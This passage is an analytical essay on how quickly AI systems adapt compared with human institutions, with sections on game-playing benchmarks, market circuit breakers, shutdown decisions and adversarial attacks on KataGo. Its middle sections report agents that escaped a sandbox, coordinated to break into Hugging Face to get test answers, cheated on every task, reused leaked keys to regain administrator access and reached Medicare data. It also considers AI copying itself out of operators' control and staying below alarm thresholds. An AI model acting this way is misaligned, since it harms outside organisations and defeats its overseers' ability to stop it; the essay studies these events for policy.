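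Present-day agents often make poor use of evidence. In *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), 12 AI systems played 120 hands of poker against a program that switched among three fixed styles, such as calling every bet. The best system won 343 big blinds, the unit of the stakes. The researchers' estimate implies about 1,139 for an expert who knew all three styles. Five of the 12 systems won less when they could remember earlier hands, although some of those differences were within the margin of error. One system won 115 with its memory and 317 without it. The program was also easy to learn about because it never adapted to the systems.

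In another task, the researchers changed the structure of a database halfway through. Agents often kept relying on what they had learned early on, even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

Physical trials add a delay that more thought can't remove. Amodei points out that experiments on cells can take days or weeks, and that many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The same is true of weapons. Ukraine learned from flying its new interceptor drones that some were hard to control at high speed. A military AI system may have to use a new tactic and wait to see how the enemy responds.

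After an AI system writes a repair for a software flaw, a person or another system must check it. Automatic tests are not enough, as experts found when they reviewed patches for the AI Cyber Challenge flaws. If a system writes repairs faster than people can review them, its operators must either wait or install repairs that may not work or may open new weaknesses.

### Reacting to the wrong thing

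A system that learns quickly gives recent events more weight, which makes it easier to mislead. Suppose an opponent attacks from the left 60% of the time, and a system defends whichever side the opponent has used more often lately. If the system counts only the last five attacks, it will defend the less likely side about 32% of the time. If it counts the last 101, this falls to about 2%. But if the opponent then starts to favour the right, the system that counts five attacks will typically switch after about three, while the one that counts 101 will take about 50.

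Faster thinking doesn't remove this trade-off, because both systems are waiting for attacks. *SAGE* (2026), a method for game-playing agents, handles the trade-off by keeping one summary of all an opponent's past play and another of recent play, with a setting for how much each counts. The best setting depends on how often the opponent changes, which the system may not know.

Asawa and colleagues describe an agent that overreacted while forecasting furniture sales. Each time, it received one overall score for dozens of predictions, so it could not tell from the score which product it had got wrong. After scoring 0.945 out of 1, it decided that it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed in New York, and forecast almost no growth for the next five years. When its next score slipped to 0.936, it decided that it had predicted too few, and forecast growth of about 16% a year.

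An opponent can cause such errors deliberately. Suppose that criminals send an insurer thousands of false claims that resemble those of honest customers in one city. A system that retrains every night may start to reject the honest claims, and the insurer may have to switch it off. Monthly retraining would give the insurer's staff more time to notice the trick. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) shows that AI agents can influence how other agents learn in simple repeated games through their play alone. The experiments involved only AI agents, but people who understood how a system learns might do the same.

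A system is most vulnerable when it abandons safe play to exploit a weakness. *StratFormer* (2026), a program for games with hidden information, departs further from safe play the more exploitable its opponent seems. This is sensible against a weak opponent, but an opponent who fakes a weakness can draw the system into a position that is easy to attack.

Reacting at once can also give away information. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) describes the options a defender has when it suspects that an intruder has taken over a computer. The defender can isolate the machine immediately, which limits the damage but may show the intruder that someone has noticed. It can instead let the intruder continue in a controlled setting and learn what the intruder wants, which is slower but may lead to a better repair.

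An AI system can also protect itself by testing a change before adopting it. In *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), groups of four AI agents bid against one another in repeated auctions and revised their written strategies between rounds. In one version, the agents adopted almost every revision. In the other, each agent first compared its old and new strategies in 64 simulated auctions against recent versions of its opponents, and switched only if the new strategy earned sufficiently more.

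The agents that tested first adopted 0.78 revisions per round as a group, compared with 3.98 for the others. Their bids also ended less than half as far from the equilibrium strategy as the others' bids did. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that making fewer changes caused the smaller gap, because they never ran the testing version without its acceptance rule. The agents also had accurate copies of their opponents' past strategies, which an enemy would not provide.

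### Simulation, parallel trials and copying

People who expect AI systems to adapt very fast argue, among other things, that a system can replace much of its waiting with simulation. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes a negotiating agent that builds a model of its opponent from past behaviour, tries several replies against the model and uses the best. Its results improved over repeated negotiations without changes to its weights.

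Because the model imitates the opponent's average behaviour over time, it may be slow to reflect a sudden change. A simulation can also leave out what matters, as it did for the agents that played Hearthstone Battlegrounds. Simulation is likely to work best where the rules are known, as in software, and worst where it has to predict what a person will think of next.

An AI system can adapt faster by running many trials at the same time. Suppose an interceptor design needs 60 test flights, and each flight and its analysis take a day. Running them one after another takes 60 days. If engineers can fly 20 at once and need the results of each batch to plan the next, they finish in three days. More aircraft would not help unless the engineers also needed fewer batches. Better analysis might reduce the number of batches they need, so intelligence can reduce the waiting even though it can't make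 a flight shorter.

When an AI system tests tactics against a real opponent, the opponent can learn from the tests too. A system that tries a hundred tactics at once may quickly find one that works, but it also reveals all of them to its opponent. It can run these tests in parallel only if the opponent is active in many places. A bank's fraud filter processes attempts by thousands of criminals every day, while a system negotiating with one government has only one opponent to observe.

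Copying is the strongest of these advantages. Once one copy records a lesson in a shared store, every other connected copy can use it within moments. Distributing a digital change therefore adds almost nothing to the response time, unless the change also requires new equipment.

Copying spreads mistakes as fast as it spreads useful lessons. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) warns that if all tasks share one memory, a rule learned from one kind of programming error may carry over to tasks where it doesn't belong. In the bank experiment, Tablan and colleagues let agents save lessons only after a task had ended, to avoid storing confident mistakes. If an agent failed and received no correction, it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. Waiting until the end of a task causes little delay when the task takes minutes. In a conflict where the result of a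 move takes weeks to appear, the same rule would delay each lesson by weeks.

### Whether the limits will hold

Amodei's essay is the best-known argument that the outside world will slow AI down. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, constraints from people such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, since hiring more pilots doesn't help when there are no planes left.

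But Amodei expects intelligence to work around many of these limits over time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, and he thinks major biological discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on an economics blog, agrees with much of his essay but expects human imperfections and existing laws and institutions to slow progress more than he predicts.

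*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is more confident that AI can overcome these limits. Its simple model implies that about a thousandfold increase in AI research effort would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. It raises the requirement to ten thousandfold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and still expects AI research effort to grow far more than that. It argues that abundant AI labour would let researchers design each experiment much more carefully, extract more from existing data and build robots to run more trials. It adds that the slowest fields do not determine average progress, so a century of advances could come mostly from fields such as mathematics and computer science.

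That last argument is reasonable for technology as a whole but weaker for a conflict, because an opponent can choose where to fight. If an AI system adapts within an hour in software and within a month on the ground, its opponents have a reason to move the conflict to the ground. The system's average speed then matters less than its speed in the slowest area it has to defend.

The human constraints Amodei describes may also be weaker in a conflict, because he assumes an AI system that would not want to break laws or harm people. A hostile system could ignore the rules on clinical trials, though it would still have to wait for a cell culture to grow.

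Much of the disagreement is about time. Amodei himself says that a hard limit in the short run may be overcome in the long run. In the battlefield illustration, faster thought cut the response time from 30 days to about 20. If the system spent a year building better sensors and automated test sites, and these cut observation and action from 20 days to 5, it would respond about six times as fast as it originally did. In a six-month war, it would get that benefit only if it had started building before the war began.

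## How fast human institutions respond, and how they slow a contest down

Human institutions also have fixed delays, which differ by level. A monitoring program can raise an alarm within minutes. The engineer on call may take hours to act on it, the company days or weeks to change its policy, and a parliament years to pass a law. In two incidents in 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers and left records detailed enough to show how long most of these levels took to respond.

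### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
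| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff take the compromised system offline |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
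| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | After a third alert, OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

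The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups. Greenblatt (2026), summarising their findings, says that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents needed less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked on every task in the test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's log shows that an agent posted the stolen credentials for the others to use 26 minutes after the first leak of Hugging Face's internal data.

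OpenAI's alarms worked fairly well. On 27 June, staff traced the suspicious activity to the test and saw that agents were using a message board. They still advised against stopping the run, and the agents had another three weeks. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to early signals, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand what the messages meant. The delay came from understanding the signals and deciding what to do, which a faster alarm would not have sped up.

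The repair of early July did not last either. Agents were back on the internet about a day after the tests resumed. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. That was quick by most companies' standards, but in that time agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and created an administrator account.

Hugging Face did better, with the help of AI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models sorting its security alerts flagged the intrusion, and AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The attacking agents had copied private source code before then, about 44 hours after the first leak.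 The attack came over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Neither company could tell on its own who was responsible. They made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face. The delay mattered because Hugging Face could only shut the agents out, while OpenAI could switch them off.

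### The Medicare portal

The second incident began earlier and took much longer to come to light. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on 18 June. It was already 19 June in Australia. OpenAI says the model saw no personal health records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order the emails and text messages later tabled in parliament, which show where the delays occurred.

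| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it internally (12 August at the latest) | up to 54 |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare (10 September) | at least 29 |
| From the email until the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator knew | 9 |

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, but staff checked that inbox only once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone saw the message. A weekend followed, and the agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

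The government's nine days were only a tenth of the total, though they attracted much of the criticism. Halving the time OpenAI took to find the breach would have saved almost four weeks, compared with four or five days from halving the government's time. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

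Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed OpenAI to alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. If the 48 hours ran from the breach itself, OpenAI had cut its delay from 83 days to two within weeks, without any new law. It was under heavy public pressure, so this may be close to the best it can do.

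The political response took longer. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes plans for mandatory standards and a regulator that can impose large penalties and test models itself. The agent had broken no existing Australian law. The recommendations also include options for a new offence, which Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* describes as failing to take reasonable steps to prevent one's own AI model from causing harm.

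After a government accepts a recommendation, it still has some way to go before it gains a new power. The Australian recommendation on incident reports, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider" making them mandatory and time-bound. Information Age expects the government to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

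### Laws and the pacing problem

Legislation is the slowest level. The times below run from the formal proposal to the date when an authority can enforce the main duties.

| Law | Proposed | Enforceable | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting of attacks | September 2022 | September 2026 | 48 |
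| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | September 2022 | December 2027 | 63 |
| New York's RAISE Act, on the largest AI developers, in its final 2026 form | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |

Legal scholars call the gap between the speed of technology and the speed of law the pacing problem. Gary Marchant and colleagues popularised the term in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). If a technique is replaced every year, a rule written around it will be about five generations out of date when it arrives 63 months later. The AI Act was nearly out of date in this way. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

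Mayoral-Vilches makes a similar argument about the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products that contain software. The European Commission proposed the act eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Manufacturers assess a product when they put it on the market, and again only if they change it substantially. If an AI agent finds a serious flaw a week later, the unchanged product still counts as compliant.

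But Mayoral-Vilches also finds that parts of the law hold up well. The law requires manufacturers to have a process for handling flaws and to prioritize the most serious ones, which still makes sense when AI multiplies the number of flaws. Laws that assign a responsibility seem to stay useful longer than laws that describe a particular technology or assume a particular speed.

Legislatures can also act quickly. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, about eight months after the Commission proposed doing so. That was quick for the EU, though the effect was to give companies more time to comply. Much of the usual slowness of lawmaking is deliberate, since it gives opponents time to object and companies time to prepare. A faster legislature would make more mistakes, and they would be hard to undo.

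### Powers granted in advance

The best reply to the pacing problem is that a slow institution can decide once, in advance, who may act, on what evidence and within what limits, instead of making each decision itself. Such prior authorisation shortens response time because most of the deciding is done before a response is needed. The first duties under the Cyber Resilience Act took four years to arrive, but a manufacturer must now give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. In 2026, CISA did not need a new statute to give American agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws.

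In the two OpenAI cases, little of this was in place. As Platformer points out, OpenAI was not required to publish its detailed account of the Hugging Face attack. Australia's federal police had not opened an investigation by the time of the review, because nobody had formally reported a crime. A reporting deadline would have helped shorten the 29 days after OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, but not the 54 days before that, unless the law also required companies to look for breaches.

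Standing powers work only if the people who hold them use them well. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had an alert, a roughly correct explanation and an opportunity to recommend stopping the test, and they let it run. OpenAI now plans to define in advance which behaviour requires escalation and who may pause or isolate a system. This should help with similar incidents, but an opponent that learns what triggers escalation can try to stay just below that threshold, and a threshold low enough to catch everything will produce so many false alarms that staff start ignoring them.

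### What stock exchanges did about speed

Financial exchanges have dealt with competition at machine speed for longer than most institutions. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two products that follow the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and one in New York. When the price moved in one city, a fast firm could make a nearly certain profit by trading in the other before its price caught up. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit on each hardly changed, so firms had to keep getting faster to earn the same amount. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip by three milliseconds.

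The race exists because exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a firm has posted an offer to sell, and news arrives that makes the offer too cheap. The firm tries to withdraw it while nine equally fast rivals try to accept it, so the firm's message arrives first only one time in ten. It covers its losses from the other nine times by giving all its customers worse prices.

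Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges should instead collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and execute them together at one price. A trader who is faster by δ gains from it only when the news arrives so late in the interval that the slower trader misses the auction. With an interval of length τ, this happens in a fraction of cases:

share of cases decided by speed = δ/τ

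If the lead is a ten-thousandth of a second and the interval is a tenth of a second, the share is 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of cases, traders compete on price.

Few exchanges have tried this, so most of the evidence on its benefits is indirect. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used message records from the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts to trade. They found about one race a minute in each large company's shares, and these races made up about a fifth of trading volume. They estimated that eliminating the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%, but they calculated this from a market that had not changed its design.

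Slowing only some traders can backfire. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began to delay most orders by a few milliseconds but exempted certain orders that posted new prices. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that fast firms able to use the exemption gained, while trading costs rose across the market.

A circuit breaker is a blunter tool that stops trading after a large price move. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, an automated program began selling about $4.1 billion of stock index futures without regard to price. According to the American regulators' report, the price fell more than 5% in under five minutes, while fast trading programs passed the same contracts back and forth. Then an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon recovered.

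No human could have made that decision in time, but people at the exchange had made it earlier, when they wrote the rule. Individual shares had no such rule, and some briefly traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Five weeks after the crash, the regulator approved pauses for individual shares. It could act that quickly because it already had authority over the exchanges' rules.

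Circuit breakers can also make a panic worse. China introduced one on 4 January 2016 that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice within four days, the second time less than half an hour after opening, and the authorities then suspended it. Many observers blamed the falls on traders who rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from selling.

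### Carrying the idea over to AI

An exchange can pause trading because every order passes through its computers. Nobody has that much control in a war, or in a contest between hackers and everyone else, but many institutions control a step that an opponent has to complete. A bank can hold large transfers to new recipients for a day, and a land registry can refuse to record a sale until the owner has confirmed it by post. An AI system that can invent a new fraud every minute still has to wait a day to collect the money, which gives the bank time to notice the fraud.

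The auction formula also shows how long such delays would have to be. Suppose an AI system needs one day to answer a change and an institution needs 30. If both may change their rules only once a month, the 29-day lead still decides about 97% of cases. If they may change them only once a year, it decides 8%, but everyone has to live with known mistakes for up to a year. Batching works well in markets because the differences in speed are tiny, but the differences between machines and governments are huge.

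If fighting stops for 40 days, the institution has time to prepare its response, but the AI system has the same 40 days to invent new moves. Slow responses no longer hurt the institution during the pause, but the AI system keeps any advantage it has in inventing moves, unless the pause also stops the system itself.

**Disconnection** requires the operators to know where every copy is running, to control those machines and to manage without the system. OpenAI had all the copies on its own computers and still needed more than a week to shut them down. It began stopping the tests on 19 July and had reported all work with the model family shut down by 23 July, but found another version running on 29 July. What agents have learned can also remain available to others after they are stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used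 them to regain administrator access. A capable opponent would try to copy itself to a machine the operators don't control, where they couldn't disconnect it.

Dependence on the AI makes disconnection slower as well as more expensive. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the loss that switching off would prevent, and D the cost of doing without the system. Switching off is worthwhile when:

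p > D/L

If ignoring a real alarm about an AI system would cost $100 million and shutting the system down would cost $1 million, a 1% chance that the alarm is real is enough to justify shutting it down. If a hospital network has come to rely on the system and a shutdown would cost $50 million, its managers should wait until they are at least 50% sure, and gathering that evidence takes time. Institutions can keep the cost of a shutdown low by maintaining and practising manual procedures, but this uses up some of the savings that made the AI attractive.

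**Limits on computing power** require governments to know who holds the chips and what the chips are used for. They also do little to slow a response when most of the time goes to steps other than the AI system's thinking. In the earlier software repair example, testing takes an hour, so a tenfold cut in the system's thinking speed would lengthen its response only from 1.03 hours to 1.3. The limits would do more to reduce how many copies can run and how many things they can try at once. They weaken as developers learn to get the same results from less computing, and they give little protection against a group that bought its chips before the rules came in.

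**Limits on access** to AI models can hinder defenders more than attackers. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The attacking agents, which OpenAI was testing with some safeguards switched off, were not blocked in this way. Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead, which anyone can download and run, and advises other defenders to have one ready before an incident.

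### Head starts for defenders

A developer can give defenders the new tools first, instead of slowing the attacker. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams access to its models' cyber abilities, though only after the attack. Early access helps only defenders who can use the tools. Large software makers usually can, but a small hospital may have nobody to run them. Admitting more defenders also raises the chance that one of them leaks the tools.

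The head start must also last until customers have installed the patch. If defenders get a model 30 days early and take 20 days to find a flaw and write the patch, customers have ten days left to install it, but the median organisation in Verizon's data took 43. Heldt and colleagues also found no guarantee that the tool will help defenders more than attackers.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has proposed a broader version of this idea. When a leading developer first reaches a dangerous capability, few others can afford to match it, but the cost then falls year by year until almost anyone can. Toner calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. If the cost starts at C₀, falls by a factor of r each year, and becomes affordable to criminals at C₁, then the buffer in years is:

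B = log(C₀/C₁) / log(r)

If a capability costs $100 million today and its cost falls to a third each year, it will cost $1 million in about 4.2 years. If the cost falls to a tenth each year, that takes two years. This buffer would end at once if someone stole or published the model.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) suggests how to use the time. It divides adaptation into measures that avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them when they happen, and remedy the damage afterwards. For AI-run telephone fraud, a country might make it a crime to sell voice-cloning tools to fraudsters, hold suspicious transfers for a day, and compensate the victims. Bernardi and colleagues favour adaptation partly because controlling who has AI gets harder as the number of developers grows. Institutions may let the time pass without acting, because nobody announces when it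 will run out and other problems usually look more urgent.

Buffers protect against people who get a capability late, but they do little against the first system to have it. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and an unreleased model also broke into the Medicare portal, so the organisations they attacked had no buffer.

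### Pacing development

In September 2026 Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down together. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Știrile ProTV reports that OpenAI also postponed a new model for safety reasons a few days after the Australian breaches became public.

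A company can admit evaluators or delay a product by itself, but coordinated pacing requires nearly all the leading developers to take part and to be able to check on one another. Otherwise, a company that slows down may lose its lead to a less careful rival. A successful agreement would delay the arrival of systems that can invent better strategies, but systems already in use would keep updating as fast as before. The delay would help only if institutions used it to prepare.

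### Institutions that use AI themselves

Institutions can also try to keep up by adopting AI. Hugging Face did this in July. OpenAI is using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of records for other breaches by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. Human reviewers could not read that many records. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations.

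This mostly shortens the first two parts of response time, detection and understanding. The Australian government took nine days largely because of an unread inbox, a weekend and the passing of messages between offices. A simple program that forwarded urgent emails would have saved some of that time. Saving the rest depends on how much officials are willing to let a machine decide.

An institution that hands over those decisions takes on the weaknesses of the AI it uses. If an attacker and a government run the same model, the attacker can rehearse against a copy of the government's defences. The supplier can also change or withdraw the model, and its filters can block the model's use when it is most needed, as Hugging Face found. If the supplier's own agents cause an incident, as they did in Australia, the institution relies on the supplier to find and report it.

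## Whether faster updating frees an AI from strategy cycles and makes it dominant

An AI system that updates faster than the institutions opposing it will have shorter periods of weakness, but speed alone does not free it from the strategy cycle. To escape the cycle, it needs a strategy with no counter that its opponents can find, learn and use while the conflict lasts.

The harm that counters do in a year is roughly:

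harm = new counters per year × days each one works × harm per day

Faster updating reduces the number of days each counter works against an AI but, as the matching-pennies illustration showed, not the number of new counters. A system that had left the cycle would face almost no new counters. This difference matters most when a counter does its damage on the first day, because then even a quick repair comes too late.

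Whether a system keeps cycling through the same strategies also depends on how it updates. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, studied this in Core War, a programming game in which small programs share one computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, a language model wrote and revised programs until it had a new champion. The new champion had to beat only the previous one in one version of the experiment, and up to ten earlier champions in another. The second version produced 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles among champions. An AI system that retrains every night on only the previous day's attacks could therefore reopen a weakness that it closed a month ago.

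Later champions also beat or drew with a growing share of human-written programs that they had not faced before. But Kumar and colleagues estimate that settling on one general style would take an exponential number of rounds, and a champion they chose for its good all-round performance still lost to about 15% of the human programs. Nobody was rewriting those programs to beat the new champions.

### Leaving by greater skill

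A player might instead leave the cycle by becoming so good that style stops mattering. The spinning-top hypothesis of Czarnecki and colleagues predicts this for games that people play for enjoyment. To measure cycling, they computed an equilibrium mixture over a sample of strategies, set aside the strategies it used as a group, and repeated this with the rest until none remained. A large group means that many strategies at that level are needed to cover one another's weaknesses. In the real games they tested, the groups were largest at middling skill and shrank towards the top. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

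Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated a learner that kept a fixed number of strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the whole collection on average. With a small collection, the learner cycled. Above a critical size, it reached the best strategy in almost all the real games. This suggests that an AI system could escape a cycle if it remembered enough different opponents.

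It is doubtful that war or fraud has the same shape. The hypothesis relies on qualities that make a game worth playing, such as that practice helps and the best players win by skill, and nobody selected real conflicts for those qualities. In Colonel Blotto, two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. This is a plausible model for many conflicts, since a defender with limited staff also has to decide where to put them. In Blotto, the groups of strategies kept growing with skill, because better play meant mixing more deployments. In the Disc game, which theorists use as an example of cycling, no collection of strategies was large enough to stop the cycling.

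The samples could also have missed rare counterstrategies. Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players per game by running standard search programs with different settings. The program that beat KataGo with the ring trick loses to amateurs at ordinary Go, so neither a sample like that nor records of people's games would probably include anything similar.

### Three defences in Go

The ring trick let researchers test whether updating can protect an AI against a whole family of counter-strategies. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new attackers against each.

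The first defence came from KataGo's developer. From December 2022, 0.08% of the program's training games began from hand-written positions based on the trick, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. For the second, the researchers spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo to resist an attacker and training the attacker to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program around a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, in case KataGo's older type of network was causing the weakness.

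| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | Games the new attacker won | Attacker's training, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's retraining, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo's retraining, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo's retraining, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
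| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo was already superhuman when it examined 64 positions per move. The attacker in the last row needed more training than the defender because the researchers had trained the transformer only briefly, so that result doesn't show that such programs take little training to beat.

Retraining stopped the attacks that each program had already faced. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the two attackers that had beaten the December version to its training data. Against the May version, one attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to zero. But another attacker won 75% of its games against the May version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

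Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring trick. A person who knew how to beat one variant would almost certainly have noticed the similarity and known how to beat them all. KataGo's developer explained why the program struggled in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research. Rings of stones can differ in size, in the spaces inside them and in how securely they connect, which gives an enormous number of combinations. These seldom arise when KataGo plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn the general rule. Each attacker finds one or two of the gaps in KataGo's defense and has no reason to look for the rest.

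Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 days on one graphics processor, and training the attackers took 5,114 days, about 18 times as long. If the two sides had taken turns using the same amount of hardware, the defender would have been ahead about 95% of the time. This figure is rough because the researchers stopped some attackers before they were effective. It still fits the results, in which the defender adapted much faster than the attackers but did not escape the cycle.

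The training that gave the defender its new resistance also made it weaker at ordinary play. After nine rounds, it lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo, which had not had that training. A military or commercial AI system that kept repairing itself against rare tricks could similarly become worse at its ordinary work.

### What later evidence adds

All of these Go programs date from 2024 or earlier. Tseng and colleagues suggested training against a varied population of opponents, and later work offers some support for this. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze several game-playing programs and trained an attacker against each until the attacker stopped improving. Almost all the programs that had learned in two-player contests were harder to exploit than one that had trained alone. That is a low standard, and the result doesn't show that a determined attacker would fail.

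A system built on a language model might also have the advantage of learning from explanations. People can easily explain to a novice how to stop the ring trick, but KataGo could learn only from games. A system that understood the explanation might apply it to rings it had never seen, and so block every version of the trick with one repair. But the AI agents in Heldt and colleagues' software contests could also read and reason, and they rarely produced a repair that withstood the next attack.

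A simple model shows why the breadth of a repair matters. Suppose that people search at random and now need T days to find a working counter, and that each repair closes a share c of the remaining weaknesses without opening new ones. After n repairs, they need:

T / (1 − c)^n days

Twenty-two repairs make the search about ten times as long if each closes 10% of the remaining weaknesses, but only about 2% longer if each closes one in a thousand.

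Speed can help here if the system attacks itself, because it can then go through many rounds before people find a weakness. The nine rounds in Go were an attempt at this, and they partly worked. The first attacker had won 97% of its games against the original KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. After the nine rounds, a new attacker that had not taken part in them won only 4% at that setting, though it still won 81% when KataGo searched 512. Wang and colleagues had already thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would make KataGo impractical to exploit. An AI system could escape the cycle in practice this way, even if strategies that beat it still existed.

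### Continual retraining and human attackers

In the Go experiments, computers searched for weaknesses in frozen copies of programs, which did not learn from the search. They could play a copy as often as they liked and check what move it would make in any position. A government facing an AI system on someone else's servers would have neither advantage.

Over several months in 2023, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker against a succession of newer versions of KataGo. Those versions were training against older forms of the ring trick, yet the attacker still learned to beat them, so regular updates do not necessarily make a system hard to beat. But KataGo was not responding to this particular attacker, and once the developer added the attacker's positions to KataGo's training, the attacker's win rate collapsed. An AI system that noticed each new attack within hours could interrupt an attacker's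 learning long before the attacker had played the thousands of games it needed.

Human attackers are weaker at the initial search. It took a computer to find the ring trick, but once people knew of it, online players found other configurations that worked, and the developer had to add those to the training too. A human expert also reproduced several of the later attacks. This suggests that people can extend a family of counters faster than they can discover one.

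Institutions can also use AI to find a weakness in the first place. With a copy of the opposing system, they could train their own attacker against it and teach people the result, as happened with KataGo. Without a copy, they would have to test the real system, which could observe their tests and respond. On this evidence, continual retraining should help an AI system considerably more against outsiders than against people with access to its software. Keeping that software secret may protect the system as much as fast retraining does.

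### When gains accumulate

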